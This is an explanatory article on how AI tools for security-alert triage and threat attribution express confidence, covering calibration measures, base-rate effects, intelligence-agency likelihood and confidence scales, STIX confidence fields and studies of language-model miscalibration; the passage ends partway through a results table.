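# How AI tools for cyber threat assessment should tell analysts where they may be wrong

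## Threat assessment and the meaning of a confidence score

Cyber threat assessment means using the traces that activity leaves on computers and networks to decide whether an attack has happened, what the attacker did and who the attacker was. Many organisations assign this work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems and investigates alerts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports that these teams typically have two to ten members and mostly work around the clock. Junior analysts look at each alert first, a second tier investigates incidents, and a third searches for intruders and does forensic work.

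*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) sorts 87 studies of AI in this work into four uses: filtering out alerts, ranking the rest, joining related alerts into one incident, and helping analysts with summaries and reports. Only a few of the studies tested their tools in a working SOC. Vendors sell such tools anyway, and some now return a verdict with a confidence score, given as a number or a word such as "high". That score may not match how often the tool is right.

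### From a log entry to a named attacker

An intrusion at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois shows how an assessment builds up. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed it from the incident report and the centre's alerts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server on which one username had no password. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded three files to the server and began using it to scan other machines. Such activity leaves log entries, which record only a connection or login, its time and the addresses involved.

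An alert appears when log entries match a rule, and no rule at the centre matched the break-in. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. Another 1,100 alerts followed by 07:11, nearly all about repeated attempts to log in to websites.

The next step is alert triage, deciding which alerts to escalate (investigate further) and which to close. In Illinois an analyst recognised the attack at 07:11 and cut the server off. AI verdicts are now most common at this step. The agent described in Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* labels an alert a true or false positive and adds a confidence level. By default it starts five minutes after the alert and takes about a minute. With that timing, it would have started on the first Illinois alert at 03:49, ten minutes before the only alert that concerned the attacker's own address. Google's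 *Agentic Automation* explains that customers can use the verdict and score to control further automated steps. Microsoft offers an agent that closes the alerts it classifies as false and leaves the others open for an analyst.

Analysts then describe the attacker's behaviour in a shared vocabulary, usually ATT&CK. This is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American organisation MITRE (2026) bases on real-world observations. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques in its main section, "Enterprise". One sub-technique, Password Guessing (T1110.001), belongs to the technique Brute Force (T1110) and covers attackers who try one password after another without knowing the real one. Its entry, MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Force* (2020), lists the services that attackers usually target, the groups known to have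 used the method, countermeasures, and traces such as Windows event 4625, a failed logon. The hijacked Illinois server fits the description because the attacker used it to guess passwords over 5,164 connections.

Software often attaches the label before anyone has looked at the activity. Secureworks' *Brute Force Detector* looks for a run of failed logins followed by a success within a short time, and labels the result T1110. What such a rule catches depends on its settings. MITRE ATT&CK's *Brute Force Authentication Failures with Multi-Platform Log Correlation* (2025) gives examples of a 5-to-10-minute window and a threshold of 10 to 15 failures. A rule with those settings would miss an attacker who tries one password an hour.

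The last step is attribution, naming the group or state behind an attack. In the Illinois case, Yang and colleagues traced the attacker's address back to five scans about a month earlier, but they name nobody. Microsoft (2024) detected a break-in to its own systems on 12 January 2024, about six weeks after it began, and named the Russian state-sponsored group Midnight Blizzard, which other companies call APT29. The attackers had used password spraying, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. In guidance of 25 January, Microsoft (2024) added that, to evade detection, they had limited both the number of accounts and the number of attempts. The technique alone could not have identified them, since ATT&CK lists APT28, Salt Typhoon and several others besides APT29 under Password Guessing.

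AI tools are also used in attribution, mostly through cyber threat intelligence (CTI), the information defenders gather about attackers, their methods and their targets. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested language models that extract the attacker's name from written reports. The models give each extracted item a probability. In one illustration, a model assigns 0.90 to the name of a group and 0.20 to the software flaw the group exploited.

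### Three questions behind one number

Suppose a tool marks a burst of failed logins as malicious with a score of 70%. Its training data may have held thousands of such bursts, seven in ten of which were attacks. It may have had only two minutes of logs from one server. Or the burst may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model produced 70% anyway. An analyst would treat these cases differently, but the screen shows the same figure for each. The score doesn't separate how likely the claim is, how good the evidence is and whether the case resembles anything in the training data. Intelligence agencies already distinguish the likelihood of a judgement from their analytic confidence, a rating of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

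A second indicator does not help if it is calculated from the same number as the first. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose a display that shows a probability with an "uncertainty" level beside it. The level is "high" when the probability is between 45% and 55% and "low" when it is below 35% or above 65%. If the model returns 95%, the display shows "low" uncertainty even when the alert is based on little evidence or is of an unfamiliar kind.

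Their design also has a safety rule, which escalates any alert with "high" uncertainty even if its probability is below the threshold for escalation. They set that threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting on an alert is 1/11, or about 9%. Alerts between 45% and 55% are already far above that threshold, so the safety rule never changes a decision at this ratio.

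Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty as a limit in the model's knowledge that more information could remove. An employee back from holiday may mistype a password six times and then get it right, and so may someone guessing the password. If the two leave identical login records and a tool sees only those records, its uncertainty about who logged in is aleatoric, because more records of the same kind will not separate the two cases.

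Moosmann and colleagues give a good example of epistemic uncertainty. They took 15 port-scanning alerts from a real European SOC, drawn from 2,034 logged events. The alerts looked worth investigating, but a single lookup in the asset database showed that they came from the organisation's own vulnerability scanner. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what a tool can consult, since a phone call to the employee would settle the login case too. The distinction still helps analysts tell when to look for missing information and when collecting more of the same data would waste time.

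### Calibration and how to measure it

A tool is calibrated if its scores match frequencies: among outputs with a score of 80%, about 80% are right. Mezzi and colleagues write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the tool's answer and Y the true one. In triage the score can be the stated probability that an alert is malicious, and calibration then means that about 80% of the alerts scored at 80% are malicious.

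Two measures are in common use. The expected calibration error (ECE) puts alerts with similar scores into groups, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share that was really malicious, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (alerts in group / all alerts) × |average score − share malicious|

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each score p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a malicious alert and 0 for a harmless one:

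Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Zero is the best value of both. Take ten invented alerts and three invented tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for alerts 1–5 (four malicious) | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Score for alerts 6–10 (one malicious) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Tool A gave each of the first five alerts a score of 0.9, and four of the five (0.8) were malicious. It gave each of the last five a score of 0.1, and one of the five (0.2) was malicious. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the four malicious alerts among the first five contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the harmless one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for a total of 0.85. The last five also total 0.85, so the Brier score is 1.70 / 10 = 0.17.

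Tool A is overconfident, with scores closer to 0% and 100% than its record justifies. Tool B is underconfident. Their calibration errors are identical because the formula ignores whether scores are too high or too low, and in this case their Brier scores are identical too. The two faults have different consequences in a SOC. Of the alerts that tool A scored at 10%, 20% were attacks, and an analyst is most likely to close alerts with such low scores. If a vendor publishes only an ECE, customers can't tell whether its tool is overconfident or underconfident. The signed gap between the scores and the actual attack rate, given for each range of scores, would show them.

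Tool C gives every alert 50%. Half the alerts are malicious, so the tool is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an analyst choose which alert to open. It has the worst Brier score of the three tools because the Brier score also reflects how well a tool separates malicious cases from harmless ones. A higher Brier score therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration, though Mezzi and colleagues interpret both measures that way.

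Either measure also requires knowing which alerts were really malicious, and often nobody does. Yang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 24% of the alerts in their later period, December 2020 to July 2022. Another 27% were failed attacks, and 49% were what SOC staff call benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly on legitimate activity. The score means nothing until someone has decided whether a failed attack counts as a "true positive". Google compares its agent's verdicts with those of human experts on the same alerts, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute. When Moosmann and colleagues gave six real cases to 12 analysts, 83% of the decisions were correct but only 39% of the explanations identified the actual cause.

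### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this plain when written in odds:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, divided by the chance of an alarm if there is none. The odds before the alarm come from the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks.

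Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. The odds that any one record comes from an intrusion are about 1 to 50,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in a thousand, its likelihood ratio is 1,000. The odds that an alarm is real are then 1 to 50, so about 2% of alarms are real. For two in three alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion could wrongly flag only one harmless record in 100,000.

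The problem persists in Yang and colleagues' later period, when 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts, roughly 1 in 10,000, belonged to successful attacks. An AI triage tool that flagged 99% of these alerts and 1% of the rest would have a likelihood ratio of 99, so a flag would raise the odds that an alert was real from 1:9,999 to about 1:101. On a day with 25,000 alerts, the tool would flag about 250 harmless ones and two or three real ones. A buyer needs a product's false-positive rate to do this calculation, but TechInformed noted that Google's announcement on its security agents gave the number of alerts handled and the time saved but no false-positive rates.

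Calibration therefore holds only for a particular mix of cases. A flag from this same tool should score 99% on a test set in which half the alerts are malicious, but only 1% in Illinois. Under Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold of 9%, an analyst would escalate the alert at the first score and close it at the second, though the tool and the alert are the same.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an average over nights that differed widely. The database intrusion alone produced 1,101 alerts, which appears to leave 13 for all the other successful attacks in those 20 months. This clustering is useful, because many alerts on one machine are far stronger evidence than a single alert. The hijacked server set off 1,100 in a four-hour window, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine. But 1,069 of them had the same cause, and a tool that multiplied in a likelihood ratio for each, as if they were independent,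 would be far too confident.

### Four conditions that an ordinary score misses

Verdicts are weakest under four conditions, and the usual confidence score can stay high in all of them. The first is planted evidence, such as a false flag that makes an attack look like another group's work. The score for the wrong group goes up because the model doesn't account for the possibility that someone planted the traces. The second is a short observation window, which is the stretch of time or number of events on which a verdict rests. A score of 80% looks the same on the screen after ten events as after ten thousand. The third is a loose match to known patterns. A tool that has to divide its probability among the entries of a catalogue can give a high score to the best of several poor candidates, unless its designers allow it to abstain and pass the case to a person. The fourth is a new technique,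 such as those that ATT&CK's October 2026 release added for attacks involving AI. A tool trained earlier has no correct label for it, and the tool's calibration on older attacks doesn't show how far off its score is.

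## How intelligence agencies put uncertainty into words

Intelligence analysts have long had to tell readers how likely a judgement is and how well supported it is. British and American analysts now state these separately, as likelihood and analytic confidence. Their governments wrote the rules for human judgements, but a security team can apply the same separation to an AI tool's output.

### The American and British scales

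US intelligence agencies follow common rules set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The directive lists two sets of seven terms for likelihood and gives each matching pair a percentage range. An analyst who mixes the two sets in one report must add a disclaimer. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which also matches terms to percentage ranges. Its current ranges appear in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

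| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
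| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

American and British intelligence agencies can use different words for the same probability. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Adjacent American ranges also share endpoints, so 80% is both "likely" and "very likely", while the British scale has gaps between ranges and no term for 52%. This hardly matters to a person with a rough estimate, but software that turns scores into words will handle such values every day, so its designers need a rule for them.

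### Why confidence gets its own sentence

The UK government describes analytic confidence as how sound and stable the basis for a likelihood judgement is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. American analysts may base the rating on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic.

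The second statement is useful because new evidence can change one likelihood much more easily than another, even when the two are identical. Suppose one security team has seen ten alerts of a certain kind, seven of them malicious, and another team has seen 1,000, of which 700 were malicious. Both teams would call the next such alert "likely" to be malicious, at 70%. If the next five turn out to be harmless, the first team's figure falls to 7/15, or 47%, which is a "roughly even chance", while the second team's figure stays at about 70%.

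The rule about separate sentences followed years of confusion, which the National Intelligence University (2024) traced in a paper written five years before ODNI released it. The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes included confidence levels without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether analysts properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, told analysts to give a confidence level but did not define one. Senior readers were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared together, and in 2013 an official, Robert Cardillo, ordered analysts to state them separately in the most prominent reports. Since 2015, ICD 203 has banned analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

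Analysts can state a judgement's probability and their confidence in it separately, but the two have to be compatible. In the paper's example, analysts could plausibly say with moderate confidence that an imaginary country, Sylvania, will "probably" invade its neighbour tomorrow. It would make no sense for them to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, because weak evidence cannot support a probability near 100%. An AI tool that returns 95% after two minutes of logs may have the same problem. Its designers could make it check for near-certain judgements based on weak evidence and warn the analyst.

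The same paper found that agencies disagreed about what confidence should cover. All of them put most weight on the quality of the sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions or the potential for deception. This difference would be serious in a false-flag case, since planted evidence can look excellent to an analyst who isn't rating the chance of deception. The paper also noted an apparent habit of rating confidence as "moderate" in most reports, which would make the rating nearly useless.

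### What readers take the words to mean

Analysts can follow the scale exactly and still mislead readers who attach their own meanings to the words. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) tested this with 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant looked at three network charts in which lines connected 12 people to a central point. For each line, they estimated how likely the connected person was to belong to an insurgent group.

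One chart had the seven British terms plus "roughly even chance" on its lines. In the others, the lines ranged from white to black or from thin to thick. Participants had no key to any chart. The researchers showed four of the lines in each chart twice to see whether people gave the same answer.

| | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (1 = estimates rise in step with the intended probability, 0 = chance) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
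| Average gap between the highest and lowest estimates of one item | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |
| Same estimate on the second viewing | 84% | 63% | 54% |

Words did better than thickness on sensitivity and on repeated answers, but the other differences in the table were not statistically significant. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates was wide in all three formats. It exaggerates ordinary disagreement, though, because it depends on the two most extreme people. Shading needs a key, because only 81% of participants took a darker line to mean a higher probability.

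The median participant put "likely" at 70% and "highly likely" at 85%, both within the British ranges, but put "realistic possibility" at 60%, although it means less than 50%. The worst error was for "remote chance", which means at most about 5% but had a median answer of 30%. The median for "highly unlikely" was 10%, so the typical participant had the two terms in the wrong order. The participants were not native English speakers, and native speakers may do better. Still, NATO members exchange reports in English, and the errors were largest at the low end of the scale, where most security alerts belong.

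Giving each word an official range doesn't reliably solve the problem. Dhami and colleagues cite earlier research in which people had trouble setting aside their own meanings for such terms. They also describe research in which analysts who had to combine several verbal probabilities relied on guesswork and became less accurate.

### The dispute over numbers

The UK government says it uses words instead of exact figures such as "70%" because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so readers would take an exact figure to be more precise than it is. This is the best argument for words. An analyst who has read six conflicting reports about a foreign leader's intentions cannot calculate whether the probability is 65% or 70%. People also find words more natural, and not every reader is comfortable with numbers.

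A former analyst made a related complaint in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, that ICD 203 expects people to judge probabilities in steps of five percentage points, though only the ranges at the two ends of the scale are that narrow and the rest are 10 to 25 points wide. The analyst's more damaging observation, from experience, is that very few of thousands of assessments used the ICD 203 framework.

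The case for numbers is that they mean the same thing to writer and reader, and can be combined by arithmetic. An analyst can avoid false precision by giving a range, such as "55% to 70%". Numbers also let others check the analyst's calibration later. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in 1976, with letters beside them to show confidence in the sources, but later dropped the scheme.

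The case for numbers is stronger in alert triage than in most intelligence work, because words hide differences that change decisions. The American term "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so a team can't tell from it whether an alert is above the 9% threshold from Chowdhury and Tanvir's cost rule. On the British scale, the Illinois base rate of about 0.01% and the 1% probability after a detector's flag are both a "remote chance", so a reader wouldn't learn that the flag had raised the probability of an attack about a hundredfold.

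The objection about false precision still applies to many AI scores, which have two decimal places whether or not anyone has compared them with outcomes. A sensible rule is to show a number, preferably a range, beside the standard term when a team has tested the tool on similar cases. Teams seldom learn the true answer for attribution, so a broad term with its range reflects the uncertainty better than "92%".

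### How officials reacted to AI findings

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI finding reaches people who must act on it. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials faced a fictional threat to an election and received invented outputs from a plausible machine-learning classifier.

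The officials examined the AI findings much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They generally trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to determine why. They thought an AI finding could start an investigation and guide the search for more information, but could not alone justify high-stakes action. A similar distinction applies to cyber assessments, where a tool that counts thousands of failed logins is identifying an event, but naming the government behind them is a claim about cause and intent.

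Officials were much more willing to trust an AI finding when it had support from sources that did not depend on AI and that people could interpret. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could inspect. Relying on corroboration is reasonable as long as the second source is independent. If an analyst confirms a tool's verdict by reading the same planted log entry the tool read, the evidence is no stronger.

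Participants' technical knowledge varied so much that the experts dominated parts of the discussion, and one participant did not feel able to decide. The study used one scenario with 16 people, who knew that researchers were watching, and no comparison group received the same findings from a human source. It is good evidence of what officials ask for, but weaker evidence of how they would decide under pressure. AI has also become far more familiar since then, and Hughes and colleagues expected the demand for reassurance to fall.

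They made six recommendations:

- British assessment authorities should write guidance with standard terms for the limits of AI findings, and a threshold for telling readers that analysts used AI.
- Reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request.
- The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
- Decision-makers and their staff should have basic training in AI and in how agencies check it.
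- Experts should offer short briefings before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI findings.
- Government should set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis.

Under another proposal, analysts would reduce a model's technical measurements to its accuracy and its past consistency, then merge these into a single "statistical confidence" rating that feeds into the usual likelihood and confidence statements. This proposal deserves more suspicion because accuracy and consistency are both averages over earlier cases. The rating would therefore stay the same when the current evidence is planted or the technique is new, which are two of the situations where an analyst most needs a warning.

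### What has changed since 2024

The American wording rules have changed little. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list of the rules, still gave the 2015 version of ICD 203. Amendments since 2015 have dealt with matters such as annual training and the official who hears complaints about bias, and have not changed the scale. The Belfer Center (2024) at Harvard called for an update of ICD 203 to make clear who owns an analysis that AI has contributed to. The British guidance of March 2025 sets out the yardstick and the confidence ratings without mentioning AI.

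ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, is a separate directive that extends the existing standards to AI by requiring agencies to design and deploy it so that staff can follow ICD 203. Agencies must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless security prevents it. Staff remain accountable for the analysis and must be able to challenge or reject what the AI produces. A watermark is a useful prompt for scrutiny, but it doesn't show the reader which part of a finding is weak.

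Even those rules are now unsettled. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the 2024 memorandum that supplied much of ICD 505's approach to risk. The president ordered agencies to update their AI policies and develop standard testing methods, but did not tell them how to word uncertainty.

Meanwhile, the agencies have gone ahead with AI. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported in April that the CIA had used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement. The agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite AI findings. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* listed unsettled questions, including what level of confidence should accompany such findings.

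### One field for several kinds of confidence

Security teams often pass findings to one another as data, which leaves no room for careful sentences. The usual format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which the standards body OASIS maintains. Version 2.1, from 2021, has an optional "confidence" field, where the creator can enter a whole number from 0 to 100 for how sure they are that the information is correct. An empty field means the creator has not specified a confidence level.

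OASIS included conversion tables so that organisations with different scales could exchange data. The tables convert both "high" confidence and the American likelihood term "very likely" to 85, so a recipient who sees 85 cannot tell which the sender meant. The format therefore merges two judgements that ICD 203 requires analysts to state in separate sentences.

Another of the tables covers Admiralty grading, a system with British naval origins that NATO countries use for reports from sources. A letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge its reliability. A number grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if nobody can judge its truth. The STIX table converts only the number, so reports graded A3 and E3 both become 50 ("possibly true"), though the first came from a completely reliable source and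 the second from an unreliable one.

The two-part grade suits AI findings quite well. The letter can describe the tool's record on similar cases, so a finding about an attack technique new to the tool would get an F. The number can describe how well other evidence supports the finding. A finding should get a 1 only if a separate source supports it, and a second model analyzing the same logs would not count as a separate source.

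Copying a model's score into the STIX field discards all of this. In Mezzi and colleagues' illustration, a group's name has a score of 0.90. If software converts that to 90, a recipient who uses the Admiralty table will read it as "confirmed by other sources", even though no other source has confirmed it. The recipient also can't see how long the tool monitored the activity, which other groups it considered or whether anyone has tested its scores. Even a score calibrated on the sender's cases may be wrong for the recipient, whose mix of cases may differ.

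Senders can avoid much of this. An analyst can set the confidence field using a published rule, and the software can put the raw score, the tool's version and the observation window in the description or in an extra field, which STIX 2.1 allows. This takes more work but lets recipients judge the finding for themselves.

### One finding, written twice

Suppose a tool examines a break-in at a company and its output goes into a report like this:

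> AI analysis confirms with high confidence (92%) that Group K compromised the mail server.

The sentence joins two claims, that someone broke in and that Group K did it, and a reader can't tell which one the 92% belongs to. "High confidence" only repeats the score in words, and "confirms" suggests a second source that doesn't exist. After checking the evidence and the tool's record, an analyst could write:

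> An intruder almost certainly (95–99%) logged in to the mail server at 02:14 on 3 June. We have high confidence in this judgement because the account's owner told us that she was not online and the server recorded an address she has never used. There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that the intruder belonged to Group K. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one file name and 40 minutes of logs. The tool scored the attribution to Group K at 92%, but only 10 of its last 20 attributions with scores above 90% were right. The main weakness is that a public report printed the file name last year, so another group could have planted it. We would raise our estimate if we found Group K's unpublished tools on the server, and lower it if the same file name turned up in another group's attacks.

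## Language models reading threat reports: stated probabilities against actual accuracy

Mezzi and colleagues had language models extract facts from 350 threat reports, then compared the probabilities the models attached to those facts with the right answers. The reports averaged 3,009 words and described attacks by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all from 2024. Studies from 2026 found similar problems in newer models.

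### Four kinds of fact

The models had to extract four things from each report:

- the name of the attacking group
- the campaign, meaning the group's name plus the date the attack began
- the software vulnerabilities that the group exploited, by their public CVE numbers
- the attack vector, or way in, such as a link in a deceptive email

The prompt set out the steps, listed the permitted attack vectors and asked for an answer with a labelled field for each kind of fact. Mezzi and colleagues tested models with this prompt alone, then with a few solved examples added, and then after fine-tuning, which is further training on reports with their correct answers. They used 70% of the reports for examples and training and the remaining 30%, about 105 reports, for testing.

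Precision is the share of extracted facts that were right, and recall is the share of facts in the answer key that the model found. With instructions alone, the three models had the following precision and recall.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Attack vector | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

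About three in ten of the vulnerabilities the models listed were wrong, so a team that used the list to decide what to patch would waste some effort. It would also miss at least one in ten of the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited. These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the reports were several years old and could have been in the training data.

Examples and fine-tuning had mixed effects. Examples raised GPT-4o's precision on vulnerabilities from 0.67 to 0.74 but lowered its precision on attack vectors from 0.53 to 0.44. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's precision on attack vectors from 0.68 to 0.89 but lowered GPT-4o's score for group names from 0.87 to 0.68. The published scores for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and Mistral models are identical for every kind of fact, which is very unlikely for two different models and may be a copying error.

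Mezzi and colleagues also asked the models to profile a group from memory, given only its name and a short description. With instructions alone, the models named the right country 70% to 78% of the time but recalled only 6% to 17% of the vulnerabilities the group had exploited. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a group without giving it a report is relying on the model's recall, which is much weaker than its ability to extract information from a report.

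### How token probabilities become a score

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each token given the report and everything it has written so far. Mezzi and colleagues took the tokens in the field for each kind of fact and multiplied their probabilities:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model writes a group's name in three tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.98, its confidence in the name is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.90.

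Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a model's answer gives the probability that the model would write those exact words, which can differ from the probability that the answer is true. Longer answers get lower scores because each token lowers the product. Three tokens at 97% each give 91%, but ten give 74%. A tool that discards everything below 80% would therefore reject long answers more often than short ones, even if they were just as reliable. Alternative names also lower the score. A model might give "APT29" 50% and "Midnight Blizzard" 45%, and its answer would score only 50% although both names refer to the same group.

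The score can also be too high. If a report discusses an earlier attack by another group at length, the model may give that group's name a high probability because the name is prominent in the text.

### Calibration with and without examples

Mezzi and colleagues could get token probabilities only from GPT-4o, so their calibration results cover only that model. The table gives its expected calibration error, where zero is best.

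| | Instructions only | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From a report** | | | |
| Attack vector | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Group | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| **From memory** | | | |
| Group's goals | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Country | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Type of group | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
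| Attack vector | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Examples and fine-tuning each made calibration worse for seven of the nine kinds of fact. Some of the changes were tiny, but fine-tuning nearly doubled the calibration error for campaigns. Training a tool on a team's own reports may therefore make its scores less trustworthy.

The worst result came when the fine-tuned model had to recall vulnerabilities from memory. Its precision and recall were both 0.00. When every answer is wrong, the calibration error equals the average confidence, which here was about 91%. One likely reason is that fine-tuning taught the model what a correct answer looks like (a plausible CVE number in the right field) but not which vulnerabilities each group had exploited.

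Overconfidence can't fully explain the error in GPT-4o's confidence scores for group names, although Mezzi and colleagues call the models overconfident. With instructions alone, GPT-4o got 87% of the names right, so even 100% confidence in every name would have been too high by only 13 points on average, but the measured error was 16 points. If both figures cover the same answers, some of the scores must have been too low, perhaps because of long names and aliases.

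The Brier scores also cast doubt on the figures for attack vectors. When attack vectors were extracted with instructions alone, the Brier score was 0.46, worse than the 0.25 a tool would get by scoring every answer at 50%. With the usual ten groups of scores, a calibration error of 0.13 can't occur with a Brier score much above 0.40. The two calculations may have counted partly correct answers differently, since a campaign can have up to four attack vectors. The general finding of poor calibration is credible, but the exact figures for attack vectors are not a good basis for setting a threshold.

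### Ten repeats and a stable average

To test consistency, Mezzi and colleagues ran each prompt ten times with the same random seed and a temperature of zero, which should make a model always choose the most probable token. The intervals they calculated for average precision and recall were at most 0.02 wide for facts extracted from reports and 0.06 wide for facts recalled from memory. For group names, GPT-4o with examples had an interval of 0.84 to 0.84.

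Those intervals look reassuring, but an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model gets 84 of 105 reports right. On the next run, ten of its right answers become wrong and ten of its wrong answers become right. The score is 80% both times, although the answer has changed for 20 reports. An analyst usually has one report and needs to know whether its answer would change, and the published intervals can't show that. (A working tool can check by rerunning the prompt on that report.)

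Single runs can also fall outside the intervals, because the intervals describe averages over several runs. Gemini originally scored 0.83 when recalling groups' goals with the help of examples, well below its interval of 0.87 to 0.90. The intervals also don't account for the choice of test reports. With about 105 reports and a score of 0.84, a different selection could easily move the result by seven points in either direction, so some of the smaller effects of adding examples may be due to chance.

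A model can perform consistently across repeated runs and still be inaccurate. In *CTI2TTP* (2026), GPT-4o read the same 50 reports three times and listed the ATT&CK techniques in them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 55.2% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

### Whether longer reports cause more errors

Mezzi and colleagues argue that earlier studies made language models look good by testing them on very short texts. Three of those studies reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89 on texts averaging 18 to 106 words, compared with 0.76 for the full reports. The argument is plausible, but the studies used different models, texts and tasks. The only direct comparison is a single example, in which a model answered perfectly from one paragraph but made mistakes when given the whole report.

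*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its test is based on the daily work of a large technology company's threat intelligence team, whose analysts decide which articles deserve further research. Four models made the same decision for 488 articles, once from a short description and once from the full text.

| | Precision, description | Precision, full article | Recall, description | Recall, full article |
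|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| o3-mini | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

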